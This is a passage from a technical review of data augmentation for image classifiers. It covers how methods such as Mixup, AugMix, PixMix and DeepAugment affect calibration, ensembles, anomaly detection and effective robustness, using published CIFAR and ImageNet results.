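NoisyMix's ECE of 20.2% on clean images must come mainly from underconfidence. Overconfidence cannot contribute more to the ECE than the error rate, which is 4.4%, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Underconfidence therefore accounts for at least 15.8 percentage points. NoisyMix was also less well calibrated than standard training on corrupted images, although it is much more robust. On CIFAR-100-C, however, it was better calibrated, with an ECE of 21.9% compared with 27.0% for standard training.

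The correction is based on distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst average loss over all data distributions close to the training data. This is hard to compute directly, so Hu and colleagues approximate it with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input:

$$\text{average loss} + \rho \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\nabla \ell_i\|^q\right)^{1/q}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$, $\nabla \ell_i$ is its gradient, $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $q$ determines how much weight large gradients get. The penalty lowered NoisyMix's ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 20.8% to 7.8%, while accuracy rose by 0.25 points. On CIFAR-100-C, ECE fell from 21.9% to 13.0% and accuracy fell by 0.14 points. Even with the penalty, clean ECE on CIFAR-10 was still more than twice that of standard training.

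Mixup's effect on calibration depends heavily on how it is used. In the PixMix paper, a ResNet-50 trained with Mixup had a calibration error of 5.8% on clean ImageNet, but Krumpl and colleagues report 20.4% for another ResNet-50. Differences in mixing strength may explain the gap, because Hu and colleagues found that stronger mixing can cause much larger calibration errors. The choice of metric is unlikely to explain it, because the PixMix paper uses RMS error, which is never lower than ECE for the same bins.

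On ImageNet-R, Mixup raised the calibration error from 19.7% to 44.6%, and CutMix raised it to 43.5%. Every method in the same table that did not change labels reduced the error, so mixing labels is the likely cause, but underconfidence may not be the explanation. The Mixup network classified only 37.7% of the renditions correctly, so even zero confidence on every image would give an average gap of just 37.7 points between confidence and accuracy. Underconfidence is still possible because the calibration error squares the gaps, which gives larger ones more weight, but severe overconfidence seems more likely.

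Softened labels can still help when a network is overconfident. On CIFAR-100, adding CutMix to PixMix lowered calibration error from 7.0% to 4.4% on clean images and from 8.1% to 6.0% on corrupted ones.

One could also soften labels only for heavily altered images, on the grounds that an almost unrecognizable dog should not have the label "dog" with full confidence. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, tested this idea with TrivialAugment. In one version, the confidence of the label is

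$$1 - 0.3\,\phi^2$$

where $\phi$ is the strength of the alteration, from 0 to 1. At half strength, the correct class gets 92.5% of the label's weight.

This mild softening made no clear difference to accuracy or robustness. A stronger version, which let the label's confidence fall as low as random guessing, reduced accuracy on corrupted TinyImageNet images from 31.0% to 26.4%. Softening raised accuracy when the researchers used single operations, but the benefit disappeared as they combined more operations. They did not measure calibration, so the results show only that strong softening can reduce robustness when the augmentations are already diverse.

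### How ensembles compound underconfidence

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. This usually improves accuracy, and it lowers confidence when the networks disagree. Both effects reduce overconfidence, but they can also make the ensemble underconfident.

Suppose an ensemble of four networks sorts images into two classes, and every member makes each prediction with 90% confidence. The members all agree on 80% of the images and split three to one on the rest. When one member disagrees, the average confidence in the majority class is (3 × 90% + 10%) / 4 = 70%. The ensemble's average confidence over all images is therefore 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

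If the ensemble is right on 92.5% of the images where all members agree and on 80% of the others, its accuracy is 90%. The members' average accuracy is 87%. The table compares this case with one where softened labels reduce each member's confidence to 80%.

| Classifier | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary labels | 90% | 87% | 3 points too confident |
| Ensemble, ordinary labels | 86% | 90% | 4 points too unsure |
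| One network, softened labels | 80% | 87% | 7 points too unsure |
| Ensemble, softened labels | 77% | 90% | 13 points too unsure |

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, tested three kinds of ensemble with Mixup on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In every case, accuracy improved but clean calibration got worse. Strong label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles on CIFAR-10.

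CAMixup, a correction to Mixup, applies it only to classes on which the network is overconfident. After each training epoch, CAMixup compares the network's confidence and accuracy for each class on a validation set. If accuracy is higher than confidence, it does not apply Mixup to that class in the next epoch. On CIFAR-10, CAMixup applied Mixup to cars and ships in fewer than 10% of epochs, and to cats and dogs, which are harder to classify, in more than 80%.

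The table gives the ECE of BatchEnsemble, a cheap ensemble whose four members share most of their weights.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.8% | 12.9% | 2.8% | 19.1% |
| Mixup | 6.4% | 9.3% | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| CAMixup | 1.2% | 9.7% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| AugMix | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| AugMix and Mixup | 1.7% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
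| AugMix and CAMixup | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 4.4% |

CAMixup removed Mixup's harm to calibration on clean images and kept nearly all of its benefit on corrupted ones. Its clean accuracy was at most 0.1 points lower than Mixup's. On ImageNet, where Mixup had barely changed the ensemble's ECE (from 2.0% to 2.1%), CAMixup lowered it to 1.5%.

Wen and colleagues conclude that AugMix combines well with ensembles because it does not change labels. Their BatchEnsemble results support this, but their results for deep ensembles, whose members train separately, are mixed. Adding AugMix to a deep ensemble lowered clean ECE from 0.8% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 2.1% to 5.1% on CIFAR-100. It still lowered ECE on CIFAR-100-C, from 13.8% to 6.7%. CAMixup was also less successful with deep ensembles, reducing Mixup's clean ECE on CIFAR-100 only from 9.4% to 5.2%.

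On corrupted images, augmentation can improve calibration more than ensembling does. Stickland and Murray found that replacing a single ResNeXt with BatchEnsemble reduced ECE on CIFAR-10-C only from 13.5% to 13.2%. Adding AugMix, with a different strength for each member, reduced it to 4.8%.

Leaving one training image in eight unaltered improved clean calibration. ECE fell from 1.4% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.1% to 4.5% on CIFAR-100, probably because some training images then came from the same distribution as the clean test images.

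### How far fewer mistakes explain the gains

A network that makes fewer mistakes has less room to be overconfident. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 70%, a gap of 24 points. Its confidence implies an error rate of 6%, a fifth of the actual 30%. If augmentation halves the actual error rate and the implied rate is still a fifth of it, confidence rises to 97% and accuracy to 85%. The gap halves to 12 points, even though the network still underestimates its error rate by a factor of five.

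This suggests a rough test of whether calibration error fell by a larger proportion than classification error. The third column below shows what calibration error would be if it had fallen by the same proportion as classification error. The first row is the mean of the four networks in the AugMix paper, and the others are from the PixMix paper, which ran AugMix without its consistency loss.

| Method and test set | Standard | Expected from fewer mistakes | Measured |
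|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix, CIFAR-10-C | 23.0% | 9.9% | 8.5% |
| AugMix, CIFAR-100-C | 31.2% | 22.1% | 18.8% |
| AugMix, ImageNet-C-bar | 20.7% | 19.2% | 15.0% |
| AugMix, ImageNet-R | 19.7% | 19.1% | 13.2% |
| PixMix, CIFAR-10-C | 22.7% | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| PixMix, CIFAR-100-C | 31.2% | 19.0% | 8.1% |
| PixMix, ImageNet-C-bar | 20.7% | 15.0% | 5.8% |
| PixMix, ImageNet-R | 19.7% | 18.6% | 11.0% |

Fewer mistakes could account for about 90% of AugMix's calibration gain on CIFAR-10-C. For two of the four architectures there, DenseNet and ResNeXt, calibration error fell by a smaller proportion than classification error. At the other extreme, fewer mistakes explain only about an eighth of PixMix's calibration gain on ImageNet-R, where classification error fell slightly and calibration error fell by almost half. These shares are approximate, because RMS calibration error also depends on how the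 gap between confidence and accuracy varies between bins.

Other methods show more directly that calibration can improve without much gain in accuracy. Outlier Exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a separate set of unrelated images. In the PixMix paper, it left classification error on CIFAR-100-C almost unchanged (50.0% to 50.3%) but reduced calibration error from 31.2% to 13.8%. In the AugMix paper, adversarial training lowered classification error on CIFAR-10-C only from 29.0% to 27.2%, but reduced calibration error from 23.0% to 11.9%. Adversarial training also nearly doubled calibration error on clean images, from 5.7% to 11.0%.

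On ImageNet-C, the calibration error of AugMix combined with an ensemble stayed nearly constant as the corruptions became more severe, even though classification error rose.

### Whether the gains survive temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which only rescales a trained network's confidence, is a much simpler way to improve calibration. With raw outputs $z$ and a temperature $T$, the probability of class $k$ becomes

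$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the network's raw outputs for two classes are 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 88% at $T = 1$ and 73% at $T = 2$. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Researchers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out images, which are normally clean.

On clean images, temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, may often remove most of a standard network's calibration error and leave little for augmentation to improve. According to Wen and colleagues, Guo and colleagues used it to reach an ECE of 0.54% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on CIFAR-100 with a standard Wide ResNet. Without scaling, Stickland and Murray's single AugMix network had ECEs of 1.15% and 7.4%, respectively. The networks differ, so this comparison is only rough.

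The calibration gains from augmentation are more likely to persist under corruption. Ovadia and colleagues found that the benefits of temperature scaling do not extend to shifted data. Wen and colleagues cite this finding, and likewise found that adding temperature scaling to CAMixup ensembles improved calibration on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

A single temperature cannot suit both clean and corrupted images if a network's overconfidence differs greatly between them. For the standard Wide ResNet in the PixMix paper, calibration error rises from 6.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 22.7% on corrupted ones. A temperature that corrects the smaller error would leave most of the larger one. With PixMix, the errors are 2.6% and 3.7%, so temperature scaling has much less to correct on either set.

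The AugMix and PixMix papers do not report results after temperature scaling, so this conclusion is indirect. A direct test would fit separate temperatures for the standard and augmented networks on the same clean images, then compare the networks' calibration on corrupted images. Temperature scaling would probably reduce the augmented network's advantage most on clean images.

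## Effects on anomaly detection

PixMix greatly improved anomaly detection in the paper that introduced it, but its effects were much smaller in later tests on ImageNet with other anomalies. In those tests, AugMix usually helped slightly, while PixMix and DeepAugment helped with some detectors and hurt with others. Methods that alter images but keep their labels generally do little harm to anomaly detection, while methods that also mix or soften the labels can harm it a lot.

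### A changed appearance and a changed class

Robustness and anomaly detection seem to conflict, because a robust classifier should ignore changes to its input that an anomaly detector should flag. Chun and colleagues reported such a conflict on CIFAR-10-C in *An empirical evaluation on robustness and uncertainty of regularization methods* (2019), which the PixMix paper cites. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the methods with mixed effects included Mixup, CutMix, Cutout, Gaussian noise and adversarial training.

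The two demands are compatible in principle, because they concern different changes. Robustness concerns an image's appearance, and anomaly detection concerns its class. A system that knows dogs but not violins should behave as follows:

| | Clear photograph | Foggy photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | classify as a dog | classify as a dog |
| Violin | flag as an anomaly | flag as an anomaly |

A classifier does not cleanly separate appearance from class, because it is trained only to distinguish the known classes. *Position*, a critique of common detection methods, argues that such a classifier cannot be expected to recognize when an input is unfamiliar. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently classify an airplane as a cat or a dog.

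Augmentation could improve or worsen anomaly detection. A network that learns to ignore color may miss an unknown bird that differs from the known species only in color. But Zhang and colleagues suggest in *OpenOOD v1.5* that varied training images make a network less likely to rely on incidental features, such as fine-grained patterns, that an unfamiliar image may share with a known class.

### Results in the PixMix paper

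The table gives the AUROC averaged over the PixMix paper's seven sources of anomalies. Outlier Exposure, in the last row, is a method designed for anomaly detection.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.9% | 77.7% | 79.7% |
| Cutout | 91.4% | 74.3% | 81.7% |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| CutMix | 92.0% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| AutoAugment | 93.2% | 80.4% | 84.4% |
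| AugMix, no consistency loss | 89.2% | 84.9% | 84.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | – | – | 84.8% |
| EDSR distortions | – | – | 71.7% |
| Noise2Net | – | – | 84.8% |
| PixMix | 97.0% | 89.3% | 85.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.4% | 90.3% | – |

PixMix improved anomaly detection on all three datasets, by 5.1, 11.6 and 6.0 points. AugMix lowered it by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 7.2 on CIFAR-100. Mixup improved accuracy on corrupted images but weakened detection on every dataset, which fits the pattern that Chun and colleagues described.

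Robustness gains do not reliably predict the effect on anomaly detection. EDSR and Noise2Net both distort images with perturbed neural networks and made the classifier more robust, but EDSR lowered the AUROC by 8.0 points, while Noise2Net raised it by 5.1. Adversarial training lowered the AUROC to 69.8% or 78.9%, depending on the type of attack.

PixMix's success at anomaly detection surprised Hendrycks and colleagues. PixMix trains a network to give strange-looking blends their original labels, so one might expect the network to treat other strange images as normal too. On CIFAR-100, PixMix raised the AUROC by 11.6 points, and most of the gain came from the mixing procedure. Blending photographs only with altered copies of themselves raised the AUROC by 8.8 points, to 86.5%. Blending them only with fractals and feature visualizations did slightly better than PixMix, at 89.7%.

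### Comparison with Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about unrelated images, takes these outliers from different datasets than the test anomalies. For a labelled image $x$ with class $y$, an outlier $\tilde{x}$ and $K$ classes, the usual loss is

$$-\ln p_y(x) + \lambda \left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(\tilde{x})\right)$$

$p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With two classes, it equals 0.69 for a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) and 2.31 for (0.99, 0.01), so a confident prediction on an outlier increases the loss.

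PixMix came within 1.4 AUROC points of Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100 without using any examples of anomalies. On CIFAR, Outlier Exposure used 300,000 random photographs as outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used these photographs as the mixing set for PixMix on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 86.2%, lower than that of both Outlier Exposure (90.3%) and PixMix with color fractals (88.9%).

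The ranking also depends on the measure. The PixMix paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision (the share of flagged images that are anomalies) across levels of recall (the share of anomalies that are flagged). By this measure, PixMix beat Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 (70.9% against 66.2%) but not on CIFAR-10 (88.4% against 92.5%). AutoAugment raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 but lowered the AUPR from 70.9% to 64.6%.

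### How much noise and blobs raise the averages

Three of the seven sources of anomalies are synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (each pixel randomly takes one of two values) and computer-generated blobs. Large gains on these could raise the average even if a method helped little with photographs of unfamiliar things.

The PixMix paper gives separate results for each source in only one experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained to recognize scenes from Places365, a dataset with 365 types of place, and trained it for 10 more epochs with either PixMix or Outlier Exposure. Places69 contains 69 other types of place.

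| Anomalies | Standard | PixMix | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2% | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Rademacher noise | 47.7% | 100.0% | 90.2% |
| Blobs | 41.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Textures | 66.6% | 80.3% | 91.4% |
| House numbers | 96.6% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 63.0% | 71.5% | 86.5% |
| Places69 | 61.5% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| Mean of the three synthetic sources | 53.9% | 100.0% | 94.6% |
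| Mean of the other four | 71.9% | 78.4% | 85.3% |

PixMix averaged 87.6% overall, close to Outlier Exposure's 89.2%, but 84% of PixMix's total gain came from the synthetic sources. On the other four sources, PixMix gained 6.5 points on average, about half as much as Outlier Exposure. Neither method helped much with new types of place, which are the anomalies most like the training images.

The standard network did worse than chance on blob images, usually assigning them lower anomaly scores than real scenes. Fixing this has some practical value, for example when a camera fails, but it does not help a system detect unfamiliar objects.

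The same problem may affect the main results. On ImageNet, gains of 14 points on each of the three synthetic sources could produce PixMix's 6.0-point average gain with no improvement on the other four. The paper does not give the separate figures needed to check this.

### Near and far anomalies in OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a benchmark that tests many detection methods under the same conditions. Its first version, from 2022, used mostly small datasets and one training run per method. Some of its outlier training images belonged to the same classes as the test anomalies, which made the task much easier. Version 1.5 removes this overlap and tunes detectors on a separate set of anomalies. It averages three training runs on the smaller datasets, but its results on the full ImageNet come from single networks.

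Zhang and colleagues divide the anomalies into near and far ones. For ImageNet, they based the division on how hard the anomalies were to detect:

- Near anomalies come from SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories outside the usual 1,000, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that researchers selected by hand.
- Far anomalies come from iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), a collection of textures, and OpenImage-O (varied photographs of other subjects).

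The simplest detector in the benchmark is MSP (maximum softmax probability), which uses the classifier's lack of confidence as the anomaly score.

ASH, short for activation shaping, first changes the signals in the network's last hidden layer. It sets the weakest to zero, rescales the others and recomputes the raw class outputs $z_k$. It then typically scores the image by

$$\ln \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

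where a low value indicates an anomaly. This score retains information that MSP loses. For example, raw outputs of (8, 6) and (2, 0) both give 88% confidence, but their scores are 8.13 and 2.13. The second image activates the network much less and therefore looks more anomalous.

The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Training | Near, MSP | Near, ASH | Far, MSP | Far, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
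| Standard | 76.02% | 78.17% | 85.23% | 95.74% |
| Stylized images | 75.78% | 78.21% | 85.73% | 94.90% |
| AugMix | 77.49% | 82.16% | 86.67% | 96.05% |
| DeepAugment | 76.67% | 79.14% | 86.26% | 93.90% |
| PixMix | 76.86% | 78.92% | 85.63% | 92.17% |

AugMix improved detection in all four columns. Its score of 82.16% with ASH was the highest for near anomalies of any method in the benchmark. PixMix and DeepAugment improved detection in three columns but weakened ASH on far anomalies, PixMix by 3.6 points and DeepAugment by 1.8.

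In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on 200 ImageNet classes, only the AugMix results support their conclusion that augmentation helps anomaly detection, especially with a strong detector. With MSP on near anomalies, AugMix raised the AUROC from 83.3% to 83.5%, while PixMix lowered it to 82.2%, DeepAugment to 81.4% and stylized images to 81.0%. The baseline varied by only 0.06 points between runs, so the three drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The four methods rank in the same order on clean accuracy, which suggests that some of the effect on MSP comes from differences in classification accuracy.

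AugMix's large gain on CIFAR-100 in the PixMix paper also seems to depend on which anomalies are in the test. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) lists an average AUROC of 78.3% for AugMix with MSP on OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 anomalies, which include no random noise or blobs. OpenOOD's standard network averages 79.0% on the same test. The PixMix paper used a different network, so the choice of anomalies may not be the only reason the gain disappeared.

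Outlier Exposure's results were less consistent in OpenOOD than in the PixMix paper. On CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC for near anomalies to 88.3%, from 80.3% for standard training with MSP. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to similarity between the outliers and one of the near test sets. On 200 ImageNet classes, it raised AUROC by 1.5 points for near anomalies and lowered it by 1.1 points for far ones.

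### When corrupted images count as normal

Ordinary anomaly tests use clean photographs as the normal images, so they don't penalize a detector for flagging every foggy picture. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test does, because it adds 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R and the newer photographs of ImageNet-V2 to the normal images. A photo of a dog in fog or a drawing of a dog then counts as normal, and only images of unfamiliar classes count as anomalies.

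The next table includes a second detector, SHE, which compares an image's internal features with stored features from the training images.

| Training | Near, MSP | Near, SHE | Far, MSP | Far, SHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.79% | 61.21% | 72.32% | 83.04% |
| AugMix | 63.14% | 69.66% | 74.62% | 83.06% |
| DeepAugment | 63.51% | 68.27% | 75.40% | 78.85% |
| PixMix | 62.51% | 65.02% | 73.47% | 77.03% |

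With standard training, MSP's AUROC for near anomalies was about 15 points lower than on the ordinary test. AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix all improved detection of near anomalies, with AugMix adding as much as 8.5 points when used with SHE. All three also improved MSP's detection of far anomalies, but DeepAugment and PixMix made SHE worse at detecting them.

The full-spectrum figures combine results on clean and shifted images, but a simple calculation separates them. The AUROC for a mixed set of normal images is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by size. The test has 45,000 clean photographs and 50,000 shifted images (10,000 corruptions, 30,000 renditions and 10,000 newer photographs), so

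$$AUROC_{\text{full}} = \tfrac{45}{95}\,AUROC_{\text{clean}} + \tfrac{50}{95}\,AUROC_{\text{shifted}}$$

For the standard network with MSP and near anomalies, this gives 60.79 = 0.474 × 76.02 + 0.526 × $AUROC_{\text{shifted}}$, so $AUROC_{\text{shifted}}$ is 47.1%.

| Training | Clean images as normal | Shifted images as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 47.1% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.2% |
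| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 51.7% |
| PixMix | 76.9% | 49.6% |

More than half the time, the standard network rated a shifted image of a familiar object as more anomalous than a clear photograph of an unfamiliar one. Augmentation improved anomaly detection by 2.5 to 4.6 points on shifted images and by 0.7 to 1.5 points on clean ones. Robustness and anomaly detection therefore improved together in this test, as the distinction between appearance and class would suggest. But even the augmented networks did no better than about chance on shifted images.

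### Fifty-six networks and 21 detectors

Results from one or two detectors can be misleading. Krumpl and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained on ImageNet. The eight anomaly sets include OpenOOD's near and far sets, handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and synthetic images.

Krumpl and colleagues' supplement lists averages over all detectors and anomaly sets. "False alarms" is the share of normal images that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies, following OpenOOD's definition.

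| Training | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| AugMix | 89.7% | 40.8% |
| DeepAugment | 88.0% | 45.7% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 88.1% | 44.6% |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 87.3% | 46.5% |
| Stylized and ordinary images | 88.3% | 44.0% |
| PRIME | 88.6% | 44.0% |
| NoisyMix | 86.4% | 50.7% |
| Mixup | 84.1% | 52.9% |
| CutMix | 79.7% | 58.9% |

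AugMix had the highest AUROC of the 56 networks, but it was only 0.6 points above standard training. PixMix and DeepAugment were about a point below it. Their clean accuracies match those in OpenOOD almost exactly, so both studies probably tested the same trained networks. If so, the studies' results for PixMix differ because of the choice of detectors and anomalies, not because of training.

Even with an AUROC of nearly 90%, detectors on the standard network had to flag an average of 42% of the normal images to catch 95% of the anomalies.

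The study also found that more accurate classifiers were not consistently better at anomaly detection, which contradicts a common assumption. Among networks up to the standard network's accuracy of 76.2%, detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of these networks had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. Above the standard accuracy, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.08. Longer training with PixMix likewise raised accuracy but worsened detection. Calibration error had little or no correlation with detection among the augmented networks.

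Krumpl and colleagues then used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of results among its possible sources. The category of anomaly explained 34% of the variation, the pairing of network and detector 21%, the network alone 10% and the detector alone 7%. In OpenOOD, for example, PixMix's effect depended on the detector it was paired with. On far anomalies, it improved MSP by 0.4 points but weakened ASH by 3.6 points.

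One reason is that detectors use different information. MSP is closely tied to classification accuracy. Its average AUROC was 90.7% with normal images that the network classified correctly, but 67.7% with those it misclassified. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, scored 89.7% in both cases. ASH performed at or near its best on the standard network, and Krumpl and colleagues suspect that detectors of this kind are too specialized to the activation patterns of standard training. For networks trained with heavier augmentation, they recommend detectors that use distances or feature statistics.

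### Why mixed and softened labels hurt detection

CutMix and Mixup, which change labels as well as images, had the lowest AUROCs of the augmentations in the study. Xiong and colleagues examined this effect by comparing two versions of the ResNet-50 in torchvision. The newer version is more accurate (80.9% against 76.2%) but worse at anomaly detection. Its training is longer and adds Mixup, label smoothing, TrivialAugment, random erasing (which blanks out part of the image) and other technical changes.

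To find the cause, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes with one of these additions at a time. They used the network's largest raw output as the detection score. TrivialAugment and random erasing, which alter only the image, had little effect on detection, as did longer training. Label smoothing and Mixup weakened detection considerably. Mixup lowered the average AUROC from 87.0% to 84.0% while making the classifier slightly more accurate.

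Xiong and colleagues attribute the loss to outputs shrinking unevenly. Mixed and softened labels discourage large outputs, and they shrink those for normal images by a larger proportion than those for anomalies. Suppose the largest output is 20 for a normal image and 16 for an anomaly. If the first shrinks by 30% and the second by 10%, they become 14 and 14.4, and the detector wrongly ranks the anomaly as more normal.

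The problem is mainly in the outputs, so it can be partly repaired after training. Xiong and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer on ordinary labels and images. The table gives the average AUROC on near and far ImageNet anomalies. The nearest-neighbor detector measures how far an image's features are from those of training images. NNGuide combines a similar comparison with the network's outputs.

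| Detector | Older network | Newer network | Newer, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest output | 83.0% | 72.8% | 83.1% |
| ASH | 84.0% | 53.5% | 81.7% |
| NNGuide | 86.7% | 65.8% | 77.5% |
| Nearest neighbor | 80.6% | 79.9% | 79.9% |

With the newer network, ASH did little better than guessing. Retraining the last layer restored most of its performance and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. The nearest-neighbor detector does not use the network's outputs, so the newer network hurt it little and retraining did not improve it. NNGuide recovered only partly, probably because the newer training had also changed the network's internal features.

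AugMix and PixMix also blend images but keep the original label, which may be why they avoid losses as large as those from Mixup and CutMix. However, mixed labels are not always harmful. In the PixMix paper, adding CutMix to PixMix on CIFAR-100 barely changed the AUROC (89.3% to 89.5%).

Mixup can improve anomaly detection if training also teaches the network to tell mixed images from ordinary ones. Xiong and colleagues added a loss that pushes the outputs for mixed images below those for ordinary images, removed label smoothing, and then retrained the last layer. On 200 ImageNet classes, these changes raised the AUROC from 87.0% with the older recipe to 87.9%, and accuracy from 86.4% to 87.7%.

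## Whether robustness rises by more than accuracy predicts

A more accurate classifier usually does better on unfamiliar images, so a method that only raises accuracy can seem to add robustness. AugMix and DeepAugment together improve results on corruptions, renditions and probably real blur by far more than their effect on clean accuracy predicts. They barely exceed that prediction on newly collected ordinary photographs. Larger networks mostly improve as much as their clean accuracy predicts. Training on web images can help enormously with renditions, but largely because web collections already contain them.

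### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two effects. They take many ordinary models, plot each one's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the standard test set, and fit a line. A model's effective robustness is its height above this line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\bigr)$$

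Here $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a clean accuracy of $x$. The points lie closest to a straight line when both axes use the logit scale, so $\beta$ satisfies

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where the fit determines $w$ and $b$. The logit scale stretches differences near 100%. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy, which halves the errors, counts for about as much as going from 80% to 90%.

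Suppose one model scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. If the line predicts shifted accuracies of 70% for the first model and 82% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −6, even though the second is more accurate on both tests.

A method can also raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on shifted data, if clean accuracy falls enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is added to a model. They consider a method useful only if both are positive.

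*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) instead defines effective robustness as shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, without comparing the model to others.

### Tests on 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard networks, which they used to fit the lines, 86 with some robustness method and 30 trained on much more data. The conditions included corruptions, adversarial attacks and seven "natural" shifts, meaning test sets of unmodified images:

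- ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure
- ObjectNet, photographs of objects in varied scenes
- single frames from two video collections
- the same two collections, scored by the worst prediction among neighboring frames
- ImageNet-A, the photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them

For standard networks, clean accuracy explained practically all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Most robustness methods did not raise a model's accuracy on these datasets noticeably above what its clean accuracy predicted, a gain known as effective robustness. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and close to zero with effective robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

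Taori and colleagues conclude that there is often "little to no transfer" from synthetic to natural shifts. Their results for video are less negative, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.65 across models. However, these correlations do not mean that training on a corruption improves results on video. One network trained on changes in color saturation lost 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changed, while a baseline lost 12. On video, the network lost 18 points and the baseline lost 19.

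For individual networks, little of the gain in corruption accuracy carried over to ImageNetV2. Corruption accuracy in this table is an average over all the corruptions in the study.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | +0.73 |
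| ResNet-50, both | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |
| ResNeXt-101, standard | 79.3% | 49.7% | −0.34 |
| ResNeXt-101, both | 79.9% | 65.6% | +0.25 |

Using both augmentations raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by 16.7 points and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by 0.7. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. Most of the differences in the last column could therefore be due to chance.

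### The reply from Hendrycks and colleagues

In the DeepAugment paper, Hendrycks and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this study. They took it to imply that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts, and offered ImageNet-R as clear evidence against this. Its renditions are real images that were not modified for the test, and AugMix and DeepAugment both reduced error on them. Hendrycks and colleagues also cited the similar results on artificial and real blur.

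Hendrycks and colleagues also questioned whether ImageNetV2 is a good test of robustness. Accuracy on it is 11 to 14 points lower than on the original ImageNet test, but they cite an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that the drop shrinks to 3.6 points after correcting for statistical bias in how the images were selected. If so, much of the drop comes from that bias, and no augmentation could be expected to remove that part.

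The two sides disagree partly because they measure robustness differently. Hendrycks and colleagues often compare the gap between clean and shifted error. A ResNet-152 has a smaller gap on ImageNet-R than a ResNet-50 (51.9 points against 56.0), so they count larger models as more robust. Taori and colleagues use ordinary networks of different sizes to fit the line that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy, so a larger network that stays on the line has no effective robustness.

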